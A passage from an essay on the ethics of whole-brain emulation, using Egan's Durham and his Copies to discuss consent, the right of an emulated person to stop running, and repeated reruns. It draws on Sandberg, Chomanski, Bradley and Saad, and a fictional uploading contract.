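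Finney is mainly interested in the dust theory, which predicts that the copy will open his eyes and find himself still running. He doesn't discuss the Copies who bail out. Chalmers cites the novel too, but only in a note, as a fictional exploration of uploading. One commenter on Overcoming Bias predicts, much as Egan does but without citing him, that ems will have "lower barriers to suicide than humans" and so kill themselves more often. Another can't see why any em would choose to end.

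On Finney's reasoning, a copy loses more the longer it runs. An em who stops after an hour's work loses more than Finney's copy does, and one who stops after a year loses far more. Finney also has his copy agree in advance, by deciding to accept the end before he pushes the button, and the copy would have less than a second to change its mind. Durham also decided before each scan, but his first four Copies changed their minds in under fifteen minutes.

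## Sandberg, Chomanski and others on consent and the power to stop

Durham removed the exit the night after the scan, so Paul never agreed to live without it. Even if a Copy has to keep his original's promises, Durham had changed the terms. But Durham could easily have decided a day sooner, before the scan. Paul would then have woken up remembering that he had chosen to have no way out, and wanting one anyway. Would he have had any right to complain?

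Durham would have a decent case for saying no. He chose freely and knew more about the drawbacks than most volunteers in experiments do, and Paul has all his memories. People also limit their own future choices for good reasons. Ulysses had his sailors lash him to the mast so he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied. If Paul's panic would also pass, Durham is only doing what both of them wanted.

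But Ulysses himself put up with the ropes, and he also heard the song and sailed home. Durham gets the results of the experiment, while only the Copy has to live through it.

Durham's Copies suggest that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading may not share that enthusiasm. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for later revival. One respondent expected the opposite, writing that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast "would continue to express enthusiasm about it by definition". But a faithful emulation does what the original would do in the same position, and the original has never been in that position. If Durham's enthusiasm depended on going home after the scan, a perfect copy of him would lose it on waking.

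The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, lets volunteers withdraw at any time. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) discuss whom to upload first and suggest that the Declaration would arguably also cover research on the emulation, because it is "identifiable human data". This is a weak basis for Paul's right to leave, because data can't withdraw from anything and the person these data identify is Durham.

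Feygin and colleagues recommend a training period so that donors with doubts can drop out before the scan. Otherwise a donor might regret it later and be unable to "turn off the emulation due to ethical regulation". In the novel, the emulation has the regrets and the donor won't let him stop, and ten years of preparation did not prevent this. Feygin and colleagues would also bar research staff from volunteering, for fear that staff would feel under pressure. That rule might have prevented it, since Durham is both the researcher and the volunteer, as well as the person who decides whether a refusal counts.

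It seems reasonable to let the original's consent settle whether to wake a Copy, because there is nobody else to ask. Once the Copy is awake, anyone can ask him, and his answer concerns his own life. An earlier promise might justify asking him to wait a few hours, but hardly more than that.

### Pulling the plug

Anders Sandberg was a computational neuroscientist before he became a philosopher at Oxford. He once turned off his office computer, realised that he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was less complex than the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He was just as cautious about people when he told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that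 we may doubt whether emulated people feel anything or deserve rights, but "it is better to assume they do".

Scanning would probably destroy the brain, so Live Science compares uploading to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, generally think people should make their own decisions about their bodies, and few are likely to oppose assisted dying. It would be inconsistent to let somebody choose a destructive scan on those grounds and then deny the upload a similar choice.

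Laws on assisted dying often make a patient wait and ask again, in case the wish passes. Durham's first four Copies bailed out within fifteen minutes, so a similar rule for uploads has some appeal, but it would have to specify whether the wait is measured in outside time or the upload's own time. A week in the outside world would feel like about ten hours to a Copy running seventeen times slower than a human, and like nineteen years to one of Hanson's ems running a thousand times faster. The wait could also do harm, since Durham's Copies seemed to find the decision more traumatic the longer they put it off.

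Sandberg worries more about emulations who cannot decide. Early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged people whom "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch them off, and he is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them while trying to make a better version. In a 2013 talk, reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what they wanted. A bail-out command is useless to somebody who can't find the menu or understand the warning. Someone else has to choose for them, and storage leaves the choice open, though it could also let that person put it off indefinitely.

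He also leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if the researchers will restore a backup afterwards. Present-day attitudes to self-experimentation count against allowing it. But this volunteer would have a better claim to have consented than Durham's Copies, because he already knows what life as an emulation is like and would himself suffer the consequences of agreeing.

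The io9 writer had drawn up a list of rights for emulations in 2010, beginning with the right "to not be shut down against one's will". The list has no explicit right to be shut down when one wants to be, although a later item, self-determination, might cover it. Most discussion of emulations' rights is about protecting them from deletion. Paul has the opposite problem, because Durham will not let him shut himself down. Sandberg was discussing the novel by 1997, but neither article mentions it.

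### Balthasar's device

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is wrong to create people, whom he calls sims, who will depend so heavily on somebody else. He takes his definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if he lacks something he needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability. Vulnerability is milder if more people can supply the thing, if it matters less, or if the supplier has less freedom to withhold it.

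Paul meets all three conditions. He needs computing time, company and, while he finds his life unbearable, a way out of it. Durham controls the computer and its connections to the outside world, so nobody else can provide these things. Since the law treats a Copy as software, Durham can refuse them for any reason.

A working exit would have met only one of these needs, but it would have helped Paul bargain for the others. Durham wanted a Copy who stayed, so Paul could have set conditions for staying. Without the exit, he could only refuse to cooperate, which got him very little.

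Chomanski argues that a sim differs from an airline passenger, who chooses to trust other people with their life, because a sim can't accept or refuse anything before it exists. The difference is less clear for an upload, who remembers choosing to be uploaded. In a footnote, Chomanski allows that if uploading preserves identity, people could sign contracts beforehand to protect themselves. Durham could have done so, but his Copy needed protection from Durham himself.

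Chomanski tests whether such dependence is always wrong by imagining a genie who visits a man called Balthasar. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop into a child with good prospects. But the child's body will contain a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child, and only Balthasar will control it. It would be permissible for him to accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of selfish sadists, where no institution could help because sadists would run it. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether he may accept depends on what would stop him from abusing the device.

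Chomanski concludes that good institutions matter more than the virtue of whoever creates the sims. Durham is a fair example of why. He isn't cruel and he speaks politely to his Copy, but he still takes away the exit because it interferes with his work. The standards that make the exit compulsory didn't stop him, because nobody outside checked and the Copy had no way to report it.

Chomanski also expects problems with official protectors. Politicians and interest groups could capture a system for licensing the creators of sims, and he cites research that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He prefers to have protectors compete. Sims would earn money and pay agencies to protect them, and an agency that did this badly would lose customers. Sims might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

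Copies as poor as Peer could not pay for any of this, and Hanson's ems would have little money left over for it. Chomanski complains that sims under a single protector "lack meaningful exit options", but by exit he means moving to another agency or country, while Paul wants to stop altogether. Even a sim who only wanted to move would have to trust the old agency to delete the copy left behind, because moving software usually means copying it. Chomanski does not mention Egan, although Paul fits his definition well.

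### Watching Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, use an imagined emulation called Emma to argue that making a digital mind safe and useful could wrong it in at least ten ways, including deception, brainwashing and confinement. In their story, a company called OpenMind builds Emma in 2080 from scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Whenever she makes an undesirable choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It finds that she does many office jobs best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

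The volunteers agreed to have their brains scanned, but Emma starts out as something like an average of them. None of them could have promised anything on her behalf, and she has no single original whose memory of agreeing she could inherit. OpenMind could ask Emma herself, and by the end of her training she might well agree to constant surveillance and say she is happy filing taxes. Bradley and Saad object that consent is worth little if deception and brainwashing produced it. Their notes to Emma's story cite Hanson and Shulman, but not Egan.

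In a 2022 paper on digital suffering, the same two philosophers had proposed preventing it from outside. Developers would build only minds whose inner workings they could interpret, monitor them for signs of suffering, and keep them from entering states in which they suffer. They thought this would suit emulations particularly well, because an emulation works like a brain and we know something about which brain states accompany pain.

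Monitoring could protect Sandberg's damaged emulations and emulated animals, who could not operate an exit. It might also catch suffering that somebody was too frightened to report. But it works only if the people watching recognise the signs of suffering and care about them. Durham watched Paul throughout, and that did not protect him. A monitor that simply kept Paul from becoming distressed would have to alter his mind without his consent, whereas Peer chose to alter his own. Secret monitoring is also one of the ten wrongs on the later list.

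An exit depends on the Copy's own judgment, so nobody else has to interpret his state or agree that his life is bad enough. It doesn't help a Copy who is miserable but afraid to die, and a Copy in a panic may use it too soon. Exits could be combined with outside inspection. An inspector who only checked that the exit still worked would not have to interpret the Copy's mental state, and would have caught Durham disabling it.

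### Three hundred reruns

Before Durham tampered with the exit, he had tried asking again. The problem with this is that enough attempts will probably produce a yes, even if agreement is very unlikely each time. Suppose an experimenter reruns the same scan 300 times with a small change each time, and each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending in agreement. The chance of 300 refusals is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so he has about a 95 per cent chance of hearing at least one yes, and on average he will hear three. A Copy who agrees will be sincere, but he won't remember the refusals, because every run starts from the same scan.

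That consent mostly reflects how many times the experimenter was willing to repeat the run. The man who gave it refuses ninety-nine times in a hundred, but if the experimenter reports only the last run, nobody can tell that man from one who agreed at once.

The experimenter could reply that each Copy is a separate person and that this one agreed. Perhaps he did, and perhaps that is enough to let this Copy keep running. But the other Copies were people too, and nearly 300 of them woke up to a life they refused. If all the runs are the same person, he has already said no hundreds of times. On either view, one Copy's agreement doesn't justify the search for a Copy who would agree.

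What Durham changed also matters. Kate changed Hawthorne's mind with company and advice, which he could have named afterwards as his reasons for staying. If one of Durham's distractions had worked, the Copy's agreement would have been close to the kind that Bradley and Saad reject.

None of Durham's Copies consented. If 300 independent runs all end in refusal, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of agreement is at most one per cent. Durham's runs were not independent, so they support a weaker conclusion, but he had good reason to stop long before he did.

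*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. This would have made Durham stop. It also suggests that digital minds should at least be able to express a wish to leave their circumstances. Paul, the Copy, could already do that and did so in a speech, so the first proposal would have helped him far more.

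However, a strict ban would apply even if a Copy's circumstances improved. If Hawthorne had bailed out five minutes before Kate called, nobody could have run his scan again, even decades later on faster computers and with friends waiting for him. A Copy could avoid this by saying as he leaves whether anyone may run him again, and on what conditions. Paul might have asked for a connection to the outside world, or said never.

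### LoadBear's terms

DataPacRat's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, describes a contract for being copied. LoadBear dies in 2028, and a society scans his frozen brain nine years later. By 2040 anybody may download his mind and put a copy to work if they accept his terms. They may not torture him or load him with unreasonable debt, and they must let him contact at least one outside body, such as the Government of Canada. They need his permission to roll him back to an earlier state. His consent counts only if he is competent, so consent obtained by getting him drunk is invalid.

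The running copies have agreed to these terms on behalf of every copy that anyone starts later. A new copy's memories end with his death, and when he wakes, a script tells him that he is an emulation and that the agreement is in force. According to the FAQ, he keeps the agreement whether or not he feels bound by it, because whoever is running him could delete him and because a reputation for honesty makes it more likely that some LoadBear will survive. If his employer blocks his contact with outsiders, he considers himself free and will probably try to move to another computer.

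That clause would have helped Paul the most. Durham let him receive data but not send it, so he could not tell anyone that the lever had come off. The rule about rollbacks would have helped too, because rerunning a Copy from the original scan discards everything the Copy has experienced since.

LoadBear's terms are less useful to someone who wants to stop. When an employer no longer wants LoadBear, they recommend pausing him and storing the file, or finding somebody else who will keep it. This suits LoadBear, whose stated quest is to avoid permanent death. The FAQ does not mention Egan, but under these terms Paul would have ended up in storage, where Durham could restart him whenever he liked. The FAQ accepts that a copy may agree to his own deletion, but it gives him no command to carry it out.
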